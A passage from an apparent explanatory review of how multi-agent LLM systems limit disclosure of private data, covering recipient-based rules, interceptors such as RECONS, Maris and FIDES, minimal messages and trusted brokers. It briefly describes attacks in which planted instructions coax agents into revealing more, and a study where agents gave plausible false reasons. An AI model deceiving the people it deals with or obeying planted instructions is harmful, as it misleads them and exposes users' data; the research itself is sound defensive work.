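| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 62.8% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B, before training | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| Marin-8B, after training | 62.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 52.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 59.5% | 19.0% |

All three trained models leaked much less while becoming somewhat more useful. Utility and leakage were almost uncorrelated across individual replies, so the agents weren't making progress by disclosing private facts. This is partly because Huang and colleagues designed the tasks so that the other side never needed those facts. In real negotiations, disclosing a private fact can change the outcome. A tenant who needs to move quickly might get a lower rent by saying so to a landlord with an empty flat, but might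 pay more if the landlord has several other applicants.

The leakage scores also cover single replies. A longer negotiation gives the opponent more chances to probe, and one disclosure may weaken the user's position for the rest of it. When the trained models leaked, they often made a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

Protecting the user's position could lead an agent to lie. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of replies and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. They also excluded cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. An agent that withheld a refusal might seem loyal by this measure, but the applicant could lose the visa as a result.

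## How do rules that depend on the recipient work?

A disclosure rule has to specify the recipient as well as the field. For example, a tenant's budget may go to the tenant's own agent but not to the landlord's.

An operator can write such rules as a table. This one covers the data in the clinic's booking request, with a column for each place the data might go:

| Field | Message to scheduling agent | Message to billing agent | Shared memory | Outside calendar service | Logs |
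|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | Allow | Allow | Allow | Pseudonym | Pseudonym |
| Type and length of visit | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Doctor | Allow | Withhold | Withhold | Allow | Allow |
| Deadline and preferred times | Allow | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Date of birth, insurer, member number | Withhold | Allow | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Social Security number, phone number, diagnoses, test results, medication | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

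The shared-memory column is strict because the scheduling and billing agents can both read shared memory. A field can go there only if both agents are allowed to have it.

Suppose the records agent sends the scheduling agent its original message, including the medical details. The interceptor looks up the column for the scheduling agent and passes on only the short booking request shown earlier. When the scheduling agent then books a slot through the outside calendar service, the interceptor uses the column for that service and replaces the name with a pseudonym. It does the same in the log.

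The booking also contains a time, Tuesday at 9:00, which has no row in the table because the clinic listed only the data it started with. If the interceptor withholds unlisted fields, the booking fails. If it allows them, it will also allow any sensitive field the clinic forgot to list, so the clinic has to add a row for the time.

The rules also affect which agents need to talk to each other. The scheduling agent never received John Smith's member number, so it can't ask the billing agent to check his cover. The records agent has to ask the billing agent directly.

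### How RECONS applies the rules

The most detailed test of rules like these is RECONS, an interceptor that Ogundoyin and Ikram built and ran on the AgentLeak scenarios. It processes each message, tool call or memory event in up to three steps:

1. It detects sensitive values. Pattern matching and name recognition find items such as phone numbers, a second recognition model covers types without a fixed pattern, and a language model looks for facts that are sensitive by meaning, such as a pending lawsuit.
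2. It decides whether this recipient may have each value. A permitted value passes unchanged.
3. It transforms a value only if the recipient may not have it, using a pseudonym, encryption or one of the other substitutes described earlier. If no substitute works, it redacts the value.

The second step depends on knowing the recipient, and RECONS has a defined recipient for only two kinds of event, messages between agents and reads from shared memory. When an agent writes to memory, a log or a file, nobody knows yet which agents will read it. A tool call goes to a tool, which doesn't count as a recipient in RECONS, and 95.8% of tool calls in the test involved no second agent. The final output has no defined recipient either.

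In all these cases, RECONS falls back to a rule that ignores the recipient. A value passes if its field is in the task's allowed set, and otherwise the software protects it. This fallback, which Ogundoyin and Ikram call conservative, withholds most fields. But it would let John Smith's member number into the logs, because the billing agent needs the number and so its field is in the allowed set. A stricter fallback would withhold everything when the recipient is unknown, but it would break tool calls that need a real value. The clinic's table avoids part of this problem by treating the calendar service as a recipient.

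### Where data goes in a larger system

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether recipients matter by running 485 scenarios in six arrangements of agents. One arrangement had a coordinator and a single worker. The other five added agents but no new permissions, so every added agent was unauthorised. The researchers tracked one forbidden value per scenario.

| Arrangement | Runs in which an added agent received the value, without an attack |
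|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% (no added agents) |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents that can all message each other | 45.6% |
| Seven agents that can all message each other | 44.1% |
| Ten agents that can all message each other | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The hierarchy had the highest rate, 52.2%, under the strongest attack. The share of scenarios with a leak in any channel was between 60.6% and 62.8% in every arrangement, so all six systems would appear about equally private in a test that counted only whether a value leaked. But in some of them, the value reached agents that the others didn't have.

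The rise from 0% to 52.2% is less dramatic than it looks. The starting figure is 0% by definition, since a system without added agents can't disclose anything to them. The added agents were also unauthorised by design, whereas a real clinic that added a pharmacy agent would presumably permit it to see some data. The experiment is best read as measuring how far data spreads when an operator adds agents to a system without revising its rules.

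The absolute rates should also be treated with caution. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient, old or new, in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios. By their definitions, each of those scenarios should also count as a leak, yet only about 61% do. They don't explain the mismatch.

How often added agents received the value depended heavily on the model and the toolkit. In the five larger arrangements, the rate was 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57.1% to 65.8% with GPT-5-mini. The hierarchy's 49.9% came from Qwen3-32B on LangGraph, a toolkit in which agents share a record of the task. The rate was 24.7% with the same model and hierarchy on AutoGen, where agents pass messages instead.

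That difference probably comes from how data passes through intermediate agents. On AutoGen, an added agent received the value in 34.0% of runs when it was one step from the source, but in only 2.8% when it was further away. Each agent in between had to repeat the value for it to get through. On LangGraph the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection. An operator therefore can't tell from a diagram of the agents alone who will receive a value, which is a good reason to check the recipient of each message as it is sent.

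### What RECONS withheld and what it let through

Ogundoyin and Ikram compared RECONS with two defences that do not depend on the recipient: blanket redaction and Presidio, an open-source tool that detects and masks fixed types of personal data. They set aside 80 scenarios for development and tested on the remaining 405, in all six arrangements.

| Defence | Forbidden values that an unauthorised recipient could still read | Permitted values that the right recipient could still read |
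|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS disclosed about one point more than blanket redaction but preserved over four times as many permitted disclosures. Neither policy dominates the other under the earlier definition, though most operators would prefer RECONS on these figures.

However, the evidence on permitted values is limited. The test contained 34,581 appearances of values that should have been withheld and only 303 that should have been allowed. RECONS kept about 285 of the 303, and blanket redaction kept about 62. Nearly all of the difference came from 10 of the 405 scenarios, since the other 395 had no field that anyone was permitted to disclose. Ten scenarios are enough to show that blanket redaction destroys legitimate messages, which is true almost by definition, but too few to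 estimate how many RECONS would preserve in a real company.

An earlier check on the development scenarios included even fewer values that should have been allowed, only 17 of the 2,109 detected values with a known recipient. RECONS allowed all 17. Even if the cases were independent, that result would be consistent with wrongly masking up to about 16% of permitted values.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried an extension that masked a value whenever its recipient had a path to an unauthorised agent and so could have passed it on. They left it out because it would have blocked 14 of the 17 legitimate disclosures, whether or not anyone would have forwarded the values.

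The comparison also includes an unexplained figure. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that with no defence, the right recipients can read 0.0% of the permitted values. One would expect 100%, because nothing masks the values in that condition. Perhaps they didn't apply the measure there, but the figure raises doubts about how they calculated the column.

A more serious problem for recipient-based rules is that a simpler policy did about as well. When the researchers replaced the recipient check with one list of permitted fields for all recipients, the policy preserved all 303 permitted disclosures and left 29.81% of forbidden values readable. Adding the recipient check stopped roughly 190 more improper disclosures out of 34,581 but blocked about 18 proper ones. The large advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted fields, and knowing the recipient contributed little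 in this test.

Recipients can still matter. The clinic's table has several fields that one agent needs and another shouldn't have. A single allowed set would either withhold such a field from the agent that needs it or reveal it to the one that shouldn't have it. The AgentLeak scenarios seldom contain such a conflict. A better test would use tasks in which several agents each need a different part of the same record.

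Ogundoyin and Ikram checked which agents could read which values, but didn't measure whether the agents could then finish their work. Their closest measure was an automated score for how well 120 altered passages kept their meaning. Blanket redaction scored 99.3% and RECONS 83.5%. The score seems to reward text that reads smoothly even when information is missing, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence that blanket redaction is more useful.

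### Why detection limits every rule

Under RECONS, 10,116 forbidden values remained readable. The software had never detected 9,657 of them (95.5%). Another 452 had no identifiable recipient, and the fallback rule let them through. RECONS had transformed the last seven, but the leak detector still flagged them. Most of those seven were phrases such as "no criminal history", which mention a topic without repeating the protected value.

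Most of the values left readable were missed during detection, which happens before the rules are applied. The interceptor applies the rules only to values it has detected, so any value it misses passes through regardless of the rules. If RECONS had handled every detected value perfectly, the share still readable would have fallen only from 29.25% to about 27.9%. Blanket redaction can't hide missed values either, which explains why the two policies left such similar amounts exposed.

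Facts that are sensitive by meaning again escaped detection most often. An unauthorised recipient could still read 55.7% of them, compared with 17.6% of values such as names and addresses. In development, the detector also caught a much smaller share of fixed-format values in tool inputs (39.2%) than in messages between agents (85.3%). This is probably because a tool input often contains a number without the surrounding words that would identify it as a salary or an account.

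At the clinic, a more careful rule table would therefore do little to keep a sentence like "he has been low since his wife died" from the scheduling agent. No pattern identifies it as health information, so the agent will receive it unless the detector recognizes it.

### Other ways to enforce the rules

RECONS inspects data as it passes between agents, while three other systems place the controls elsewhere. Maris, from *Safeguard-by-Development* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025), builds them into the toolkit that runs the agents. EPEAgents, from *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025), uses a trusted agent to filter what the other agents see. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels the data and checks the labels before each tool call.

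| System | What decides | Utility result |
|---|---|---|
| Maris | A written list of banned data for each sender and recipient | 95.7% to 100% of tasks succeeded |
| EPEAgents | A language model's judgement of what each role needs | Correct answers changed by −0.5 to +2.1 points |
| FIDES | Labels that travel with the data | 50% of tasks succeeded, against 84% for a basic agent without checks |

These numbers come from very different tests, so they don't rank the systems.

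In **Maris**, a developer writes a file that lists the data a sender may not pass to a recipient, and whether an attempt to do so blocks the message, masks the data or only triggers a warning. Recipients can be agents, tools, users or outside language models. A separate language model, with no access to tools, checks each message the rules cover for the banned data. These checks are built into AutoGen's and LangGraph's code for sending messages, so adding them took only 10 to 15 changed lines in each of three test applications.

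The file lists what to ban, so anything missing from it goes through. Cui and colleagues' own example, a hospital system that texts patients about screening, shows the risk. Its file bans names, email addresses, ages, genders and phone numbers, but not medical conditions. The agent that plans the work could therefore receive a message that includes a patient's condition, with the other details masked. The condition is less revealing without a name, but the clinic's table would have withheld it.

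The researchers tested the hospital system, a supply-chain planner and a travel booker against attackers that either read the messages they received or planted instructions asking for more information. The attacks succeeded in 81% to 100% of queries without Maris and in none with it. Task success was 100% in ten of the 13 tests and at least 95.65% in the other three. Cui and colleagues attribute those failures to random errors by the language model.

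This is good evidence that an operator can withhold data from agents that don't need it with almost no loss in task performance. It leaves harder cases untested, because the file withheld little that the recipients needed. The hotel agent, for example, can book a room without the flight's reference number. The perfect score against attacks covers only a handful of named categories, so it doesn't contradict the much weaker detection in RECONS, where the task was to find many kinds of sensitive fact. Maris's checks are also slow. They added 2.5 seconds per query to the supply-chain planner, which needed only one check, but 41 seconds to the hospital system and 81 to the travel booker.

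EPEAgents uses a trusted agent on a server to match data to roles, so the operator doesn't have to write out a table. Each working agent sends the trusted agent a description of its role and receives only the fields of the user's profile that match. The trusted agent also filters the intermediate answers that agents pass to each other. If the system can't tell whether a role needs a field, such as a home address for delivering medicine, it can ask the user.

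Shi and colleagues tested this on questions about 25 synthetic financial and medical profiles. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The privacy score, the share of questions about off-limits data that the agents correctly declined to answer, rose from 4–24% to 56–98%, depending on the model. An agent may refuse a question about data it has received, so the score isn't a leakage rate.

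The utility result is weak evidence about cooperation because each question concerns a single field of a profile, so an agent can answer it without combining what several agents know. The privacy result depended on which model did the filtering. When the trusted agent ran on Gemini 1.5, the weakest model in the test, the privacy score was 58.67%, even though the other agents ran on OpenAI's much stronger o1. The operator relies on one model's judgement for the whole system, and that model sees everybody's data.

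**FIDES.** A label in FIDES can list everyone who may read a piece of data. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, a text that combines *x* and *y* gets only the readers on both lists:

*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

An agent may then send the text to a group of recipients *C* only if *C* ⊆ *R*(*xy*), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. At the clinic, the records and billing agents may read the date of birth, while the records and scheduling agents may read the preferred times. A note containing both may not go to the billing agent or the scheduling agent, because each would learn something it shouldn't.

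These rules are hard to apply to messages written by a language model, because software can't reliably tell which of the items the model read influenced the wording. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and notes that, for now, the output has to carry the restrictions of every input. The clinic's records agent has read the whole chart, so even the message "please book 30 minutes" would inherit the restrictions on the Social Security number and couldn't be sent to any other agent.

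FIDES avoids this by hiding restricted values from the model that plans the work. That model sees only a variable name, such as `#member_number`, and can have the software put the variable in a message to the billing agent. The software then checks the value's own label. If the plan depends on what a value contains, a second, isolated model can read it and return a narrow answer, such as yes or no, which a rule may allow the planning model to see.

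Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four areas, a basic agent completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the checks, so hiding values recovered about a fifth of the loss. They also report that FIDES came within 6.3% of the basic agent when both used o1 with the checks switched off. That result reflects the performance lost by working with variables, not by enforcing the rules.

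Even the larger loss is weak evidence about recipient rules, because the test used one agent and was mainly meant to stop attackers from planting instructions in emails and files. FIDES hid values there because they came from untrusted sources, not because they were confidential. Many of the failures were deliberate, such as refusing to make a payment after reading an untrusted file.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how sensitivity labels spread among several agents, using a simulation without language models. The simulation generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many ended up with a sensitive label, since a strict policy might block those. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage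 points higher when the agents communicated through a central coordinator than when they messaged each other directly. The coordinator picks up the label of everything it forwards and passes it on with its later messages. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it.

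## How can an agent send only what the task needs?

Rules about recipients determine which fields an agent may share, but not how much detail it may give about each one. The clinic's table lets the scheduling agent receive John Smith's preferred times. The records agent could send "Tuesday at 9:00" or a list of every hour he is free this month. Both count as preferred times, but the list might reveal a pattern of medical treatment, as in the dialysis example.

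The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to include only what the recipient needs. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on five frontier models that answered routine requests, such as hotel bookings, for users with a private health condition, religion or money problem. With the instruction, three of the models named the private fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but another model that read only the replies could still guess it in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases. An agent might never mention diabetes, for example, but ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The guessing rates are higher than they would be for a single reply, because a case counted if any of five replies revealed the fact, and the guesser had three tries at each.

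Models also seem to be poor judges of what a task requires. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of each real prompt that still produced an acceptable answer. For GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details in open-ended prompts. When models chose what to remove, they tended to make details vaguer even when they could have deleted them.

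An early alternative took the decision about what to share away from the agent that talks to outsiders. In *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), a separate model selects the data for a task before the conversation starts. Against an attacker who lied about the situation, this protected 97% of the private data, compared with 45% for an ordinary agent. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) added a filter that can also make data less precise, so that a travel agent learns "departing from the Paris area" instead of a home address. Together with a second filter on incoming messages, it cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84% to 10% without making the results worse.

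### A contract for each message

These filters limit what an agent knows. Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, limits what an agent sends when it has good reason to know more. Each disclosure has a contract with six parts. For a meeting request, the contract might be:

| Part of the contract | Value for the meeting |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Schedule the meeting |
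| Recipient | The coordinating agent |
| Fields | Whether a slot works, and the selected slot |
| Lifetime | One turn of the conversation |
| Onward uses | None |
| Memory | Do not store |

The application then generates a short list of candidate messages, which might range from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. It discards any that break the contract or don't give the recipient enough to act on, and sends the least risky of the rest. In symbols, it picks

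*d*\* = arg min R(*d*; *H*, *Z*) over all *d* in *D*, subject to valid(*d*) = 1 and need(*d*) = 1.

*D* is the list of candidate messages, and R estimates how much a message *d* would help someone guess the secret, given earlier messages *H* and public information *Z*. The condition valid(*d*) = 1 means the contract allows the message, and need(*d*) = 1 means the recipient can do its job with it.

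Suppose a coordinator offers the dialysis patient's calendar agent two slots, Wednesday or Thursday at 10:00. With invented risk scores, the candidates might be:

| Candidate message | Allowed by the contract? | Enough to book? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, so Thursday at 10:00." | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| "Busy on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, so Thursday at 10:00." | No | Yes | 0.67 |
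| "Wednesday at 10:00 doesn't work. Thursday at 10:00 does." | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |
| "Thursday at 10:00." | Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| "Request received." | Yes | No | 0.00 |

"Request received" has the lowest risk, but the coordinator couldn't book anything with it. The agent therefore sends "Thursday at 10:00."

The message is the minimum only among the candidates the developer listed. If the list had included only the first three, the agent would have sent the third and revealed more than necessary.

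The developer also has to know what the recipient will do with the message, because a summary can leave out the information the recipient needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents that check an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the company delivered. If each reports only its estimate of the probability that the two match, both report 50% and neither learns anything. In a fuller version of this task, agents that shared such estimates got 44 of 60 cases right, while agents that shared the underlying specifications got all 60 right.

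Letting the recipient ask first can help. In Chu and Shen's experiment, one agent had to look up a single entry in another's table. The agents were right in all 100 cases when the question came first, but in 74 when the table's owner had to send what it could, within the same message limit, before it knew the question. The question can also reveal sensitive information, such as when an agent requests a free bed on a psychiatric ward for a patient.

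### Better results from shorter messages

Xu and colleagues tested MNC on the 200 negotiations in MAGPIE, where the parties hold private facts relevant to the outcome. They ran each negotiation once with each of three small language models, for 600 runs per policy. The last column gives excess inference leakage for the most successful of five attackers.

| Policy | Task success | Attacker's gain |
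|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 37.3% | 0.326 |
| Monitor that limits recipients and uses | 40.2% | 0.246 |
| Rewriting only | 32.5% | 0.063 |
| Short receipts only | 52.8% | 0.035 |
| MNC | 56.7% | 0.035 |
| MNC with a disclosure budget | 47.3% | 0.026 |
| MNC with a budget and a trusted broker | 37.8% | 0.017 |

MNC dominated raw sharing in the sense defined earlier. The agents' success rate rose by 19.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 23.6), and the attacker's gain fell by nearly 90%. This is surprising because most other experiments found that privacy protection either slightly reduced task success or made little difference to it.

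Most of the improvement seems to come from the form of the messages. Short receipts without MNC's contracts raised success by 15.5 points, about 80% of MNC's gain, and protected the secret equally well. A receipt has a fixed purpose and contains the result that the next agent needs, so that agent doesn't have to find it in a long explanation. This requires the developer to decide in advance what each step needs, which may not be possible for a company whose agents handle unpredictable requests.

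The rewriting policy's performance is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues describe the policy as a matched comparison that changes the content of messages without controlling their later use. It did worse than raw sharing and over 20 points worse than receipts, so shortening a message evidently isn't enough to improve results.

Long messages can also do harm. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested five models that received another agent's conclusion along with their own evidence. When a model would have answered correctly alone, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases that the researchers audited, the model had copied the wrong answer. But messages often helped when the model would have been wrong alone. *When Context Hurts* (2026), which gave design tasks to teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents, likewise found that extra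 context improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

The MAGPIE runs used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all far weaker than the models companies use now. Weak models are easily distracted, so raw sharing may have done unusually badly. Chu and Shen saw a milder version of this problem with a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Given a complete table of 1,024 entries, it found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, but in all 25 when it had more room to reason. Stronger models may therefore lose less from long messages, and MNC's advantage in task success could shrink or disappear.

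The privacy benefit should last longer, because stronger models can also work with fewer sensitive details. Zhou and colleagues could delete 85.7% of these details for GPT-5 but only 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested.

Sending less is also a poor strategy when the recipient expects a reason. In *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered messages from people such as employers and friends. Leaving out the private fact kept 86.6% of the usefulness of an unprotected reply. Making the fact vaguer invited follow-up questions, after which an attacker recovered the exact fact 11.8 points more often. Replacing the true reason with a plausible false one worked best, keeping 98.5% of the usefulness. A white lie like this may be tolerable with an acquaintance, but a clinic can't have its agents invent medical reasons for each other. A coordinating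 agent that needs only a time has no reason to ask why, so short messages suit its job much better.

The success rates in the table cannot be compared with MAGPIE's original results, in which much stronger models rarely reached agreement. The small models in the table must have faced an easier standard.

### A budget for repeated questions

One short answer about the dialysis patient's calendar reveals little. But if the coordinator schedules a meeting every week, repeated refusals of Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings will eventually reveal the same pattern as the full calendar.

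A version of MNC therefore keeps a running total of risk. If r(*H*) is the estimated risk after the messages *H*, a new message *d* costs

ΔR(*d*) = max{0, r(*H* + *d*) − r(*H*)}.

The agent may not send a message that would take the total added risk above a budget *B*, or one that alone adds more than a set limit. Suppose "Thursday at 10:00" raises the patient's risk from 0 to 0.05 and a later refusal raises it to 0.20. The two messages add 0.05 and 0.15, so a budget of 0.5 has 0.30 left.

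Xu and colleagues ran the 600 negotiations again with five budgets:

| Budget | Task success | Attacker's gain | Runs in which the agent declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 0.012 | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 0.021 | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.035 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 0.048 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 0.062 | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 added 7.1 points of task success, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 added only 1.9 and increased the attacker's gain by more. A budget of 2.0 was worse than 1.0 on both measures. The researchers chose 0.5 as a reasonable balance.

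None of these rows matches the budgeted version in the main comparison, which succeeded in 47.3% of runs with a gain of 0.026. The agents in the budget test could pass some requests to a trusted broker, which may account for the difference. The table is a better guide to the shape of the tradeoff than to the results a company should expect. A budget also depends on accurate risk estimates. If the software doesn't detect that three refusals suggest dialysis, it will deduct almost nothing from the budget for them.

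### Control after delivery

A short message can still cause harm if the recipient forwards it or keeps it for years. Xu and colleagues tested this separately from wording by giving every policy the same text and trying forbidden uses of it, such as forwarding it, writing it to an outside log, storing it, and reading it after it expired.

With rewriting alone, 99.9% of the forbidden uses succeeded, because text cannot stop software from copying it. MNC's monitor, which compares each operation with the contract, reduced this to 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of permitted messages. A simpler monitor without MNC's message selection allowed 0.8%, so nearly all of this protection comes from having a monitor. The test covered only operations that passed through the monitor.

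### When no short message is safe

MNC works best when the recipient needs a result but not the evidence for it. Xu and colleagues also built 400 cases that did not assume this. In many of them, the recipient needed evidence derived from private data, so a receipt alone wasn't enough.

| Policy | Task success | Cases with a forbidden disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| MNC | 68.4% | 4.2% |
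| MNC with a budget | 64.1% | 2.9% |
| MNC with a budget and a trusted broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

Here, protecting privacy did lower the task completion rate, by 18.1 points compared with raw sharing, mainly because MNC declined to answer in 22.8% of cases. But a person can see these refusals and step in.

A **trusted broker** recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The broker is a separate service that receives the private data, does the part of the work that depends on it and returns only a permitted result. It suits the agent that checks whether a new medicine is safe for John Smith, because that agent can't do its job if the interceptor hides the sertraline. A broker could check both drugs and return "safe", "unsafe" or "ask a pharmacist".

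But in the MAGPIE runs, task success fell from 47.3% to 37.8% when Xu and colleagues added the broker to the budgeted version. The coordinating agents often couldn't continue their plans with the broker's answer, and such failures rose to 293, from 102 with MNC alone. Using the broker also took 41% longer than raw sharing, while MNC alone was 20% faster. Operators should probably use a broker only for tasks that no permitted message can complete.

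The broker sees everyone's data, so the agents' owners need a reason to trust it. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model could act as the broker under strict conditions. The parties would agree in advance on the model, its instructions and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model would keep no memory of the data, and the parties could verify that the operator had followed the agreement.

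Limiting the output is a strong protection. In the three-calendar example, a broker could receive everyone's exact ratings but return only a day from Monday to Thursday. One answer from a list of four carries at most two bits of information, whatever the model does. The model could still choose the wrong day, and repeated requests would reveal more. Shumailov and colleagues accept that the overall guarantee is weaker than that of cryptography. Cryptography can compute some results without any party seeing the others' data, but it is far too slow for open-ended work.

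Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a broker of this kind. It runs inside secure hardware, which hides the data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. They trained the broker's model to resist requests for private text and added a second model to check its answers. On questions about a private document, the three models they tested scored within two points of their unprotected versions. On a task comparing several private lists, one model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

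Attempts to extract private details from the document succeeded 59% to 100% of the time without protection and 1% to 3% with it. The checks raised the time per answer from about 2 or 3 seconds to 11, or to about 40 if the second model had to rewrite the answer. Duddu and He told the system in advance which details were private, so the test didn't cover the problem of detecting them, which limited RECONS. Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the researchers didn't test attacks that infer data from the hardware's physical behaviour or timing.

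### Who writes the message?

Even after MNC has decided what to send, a language model may make mistakes when writing the message. Xu and colleagues tested this by running a Qwen model live on 50 AgentLeak scenarios. When the model wrote its messages freely, their software detected no internal leaks, but only 64% of the messages met the recipient's requirements. The model made formatting errors and copied values incorrectly. When ordinary software assembled the messages from the permitted fields, all 50 met the requirements, again with no detected leaks.

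Withheld data did not cause the 18 failures, so clumsy writing may also account for some of the drop in task success that other experiments attributed to privacy. Having a program assemble the message is an easy fix where the recipient needs a few known values. It also leaves the agent no opportunity to add an explanation. Zou and colleagues make the same point about their scheduling protocols, whose messages have no field for the reason behind an appointment. But a program can't assemble a legal argument or a summary of a patient's symptoms this way.

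### When the choice of wording reveals the secret

Choosing the least risky message can itself reveal sensitive information. Suppose an agent in human resources handles 100 requests, ten of which involve an employee's visa. It can send either "Route to HR" or "Route to HR for a staffing matter", and neither mentions a visa. To be careful, the agent uses the shorter message for nine of the ten visa requests but only nine of the other 90. Anyone who knows this habit and sees the shorter message can infer a 50% chance (9 out of 18) that the request involves a visa, up from 10%.

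*Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows*, by the same five researchers who proposed MNC, calls this selection-channel leakage. MNC's formula could cause it if the risk scores depend on the private facts. To measure the leakage, the researchers built a selector that had access to each secret and always picked the message that seemed to reveal least. An attacker who read the selected messages still guessed the secret 22.5 percentage points more often than from public information alone. Most of this advantage remained after the researchers masked the revealing words and made all the messages the same length.

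Their remedy, SICC, chooses the form of a message before looking at any private data. The form depends only on what the recipient has asked for and what the policy allows:

| What the recipient needs | Form of the message |
|---|---|
| A destination for the request | The department and the route |
| A brief reason as well | The same, plus a reason in fixed general terms |
| Details for coordination | The same fixed set of public fields each time |

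If *F* is the form, *S* the secret, *O* the public information and *A* the policy, the requirement is

P(*F* | *S*, *O*, *A*) = P(*F* | *O*, *A*).

Knowing the secret must not help anyone predict the form. The wording may vary if the software picks it at random before it sees the private data. Refusals must not depend on the secret either, because an agent that declines only when the secret is embarrassing reveals that it is embarrassing.

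The study compared ten policies on 100 office tasks using the LangGraph toolkit. The middle column shows how often a message contained everything the recipient needed, and the last shows the attacker's gain over public information.

| Policy | Requirements met | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 100% | 0.47 |
| Contextual reformulation, a published rewriting method | 100% | 0.31 |
| Instruction to share the minimum | 100% | 0.30 |
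| Redaction by meaning | 100% | 0.30 |
| Privacy instructor | 100% | 0.16 |
| Contextualized Privacy Defense, which gives the agent guidance at each step | 100% | 0.16 |
| Always a general statement | 61% | 0.04 |
| Always a bare receipt | 32% | 0.01 |
| SICC with fixed wording | 100% | 0.00 |
| SICC with random wording | 100% | 0.00 |

Bare receipts did well on MAGPIE but failed 68 of these 100 tasks, because many recipients needed a reason or further details. SICC avoided this by using a different form for each kind of request. Two human annotators reached a similar verdict on a separate set of 100 tasks, judging 96% of SICC's messages sufficient and finding unnecessary disclosures in 4%. For Contextualized Privacy Defense, the figures were 93% and 20%.

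This comparison is limited evidence for the wording problem. Redacted messages leaked mainly because they still contained revealing facts, such as a renewal deadline and a sponsor's contact details, and any method that removed those facts would have done much better. SICC's zero is also partly due to the design of the researchers' controlled tasks, in which an attacker could already work out every value in SICC's messages from public information.

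A test on more varied data replayed messages from 132 AgentLeak scenarios. SICC delivered every permitted value and exposed none of the others. The test excluded AgentLeak's corporate scenarios, however, because they didn't contain the permitted values it needed.

It is also unclear how often real agents reveal secrets through their wording, since the selector in the main test knew the secret and the researchers designed it to show the problem. Independent evidence suggests the risk isn't limited to such selectors. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary replies from several frontier models contained traces of a secret number in their instructions, although the models refused to state it. An attacker who had studied the same model could often recover short numbers from replies to unrelated requests, and more capable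 models tended to leak more. Software that assembles messages from fixed forms would block most such traces, because the model would no longer choose the words.

SICC guarantees only that a message reveals nothing beyond the values the policy permits. If the company sends requests to a particular HR team only when they involve a visa, the permitted words "Route to HR" will reveal that the request involves a visa, however they are phrased.

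## How do disclosure rules survive when data is passed on?

An agent that receives a permitted fact often has to summarise it for the next agent, and the summary may keep the fact but drop the words that limited its use. Suppose the clinic's records agent writes this to the scheduling agent:

> John Smith can't come on Tuesday mornings because he sees a therapist then. Use the reason only to plan his visits, and don't pass it on.

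The scheduling agent's handoff to the billing agent might read:

> John Smith sees a therapist on Tuesday mornings, so his follow-up is on Thursday.

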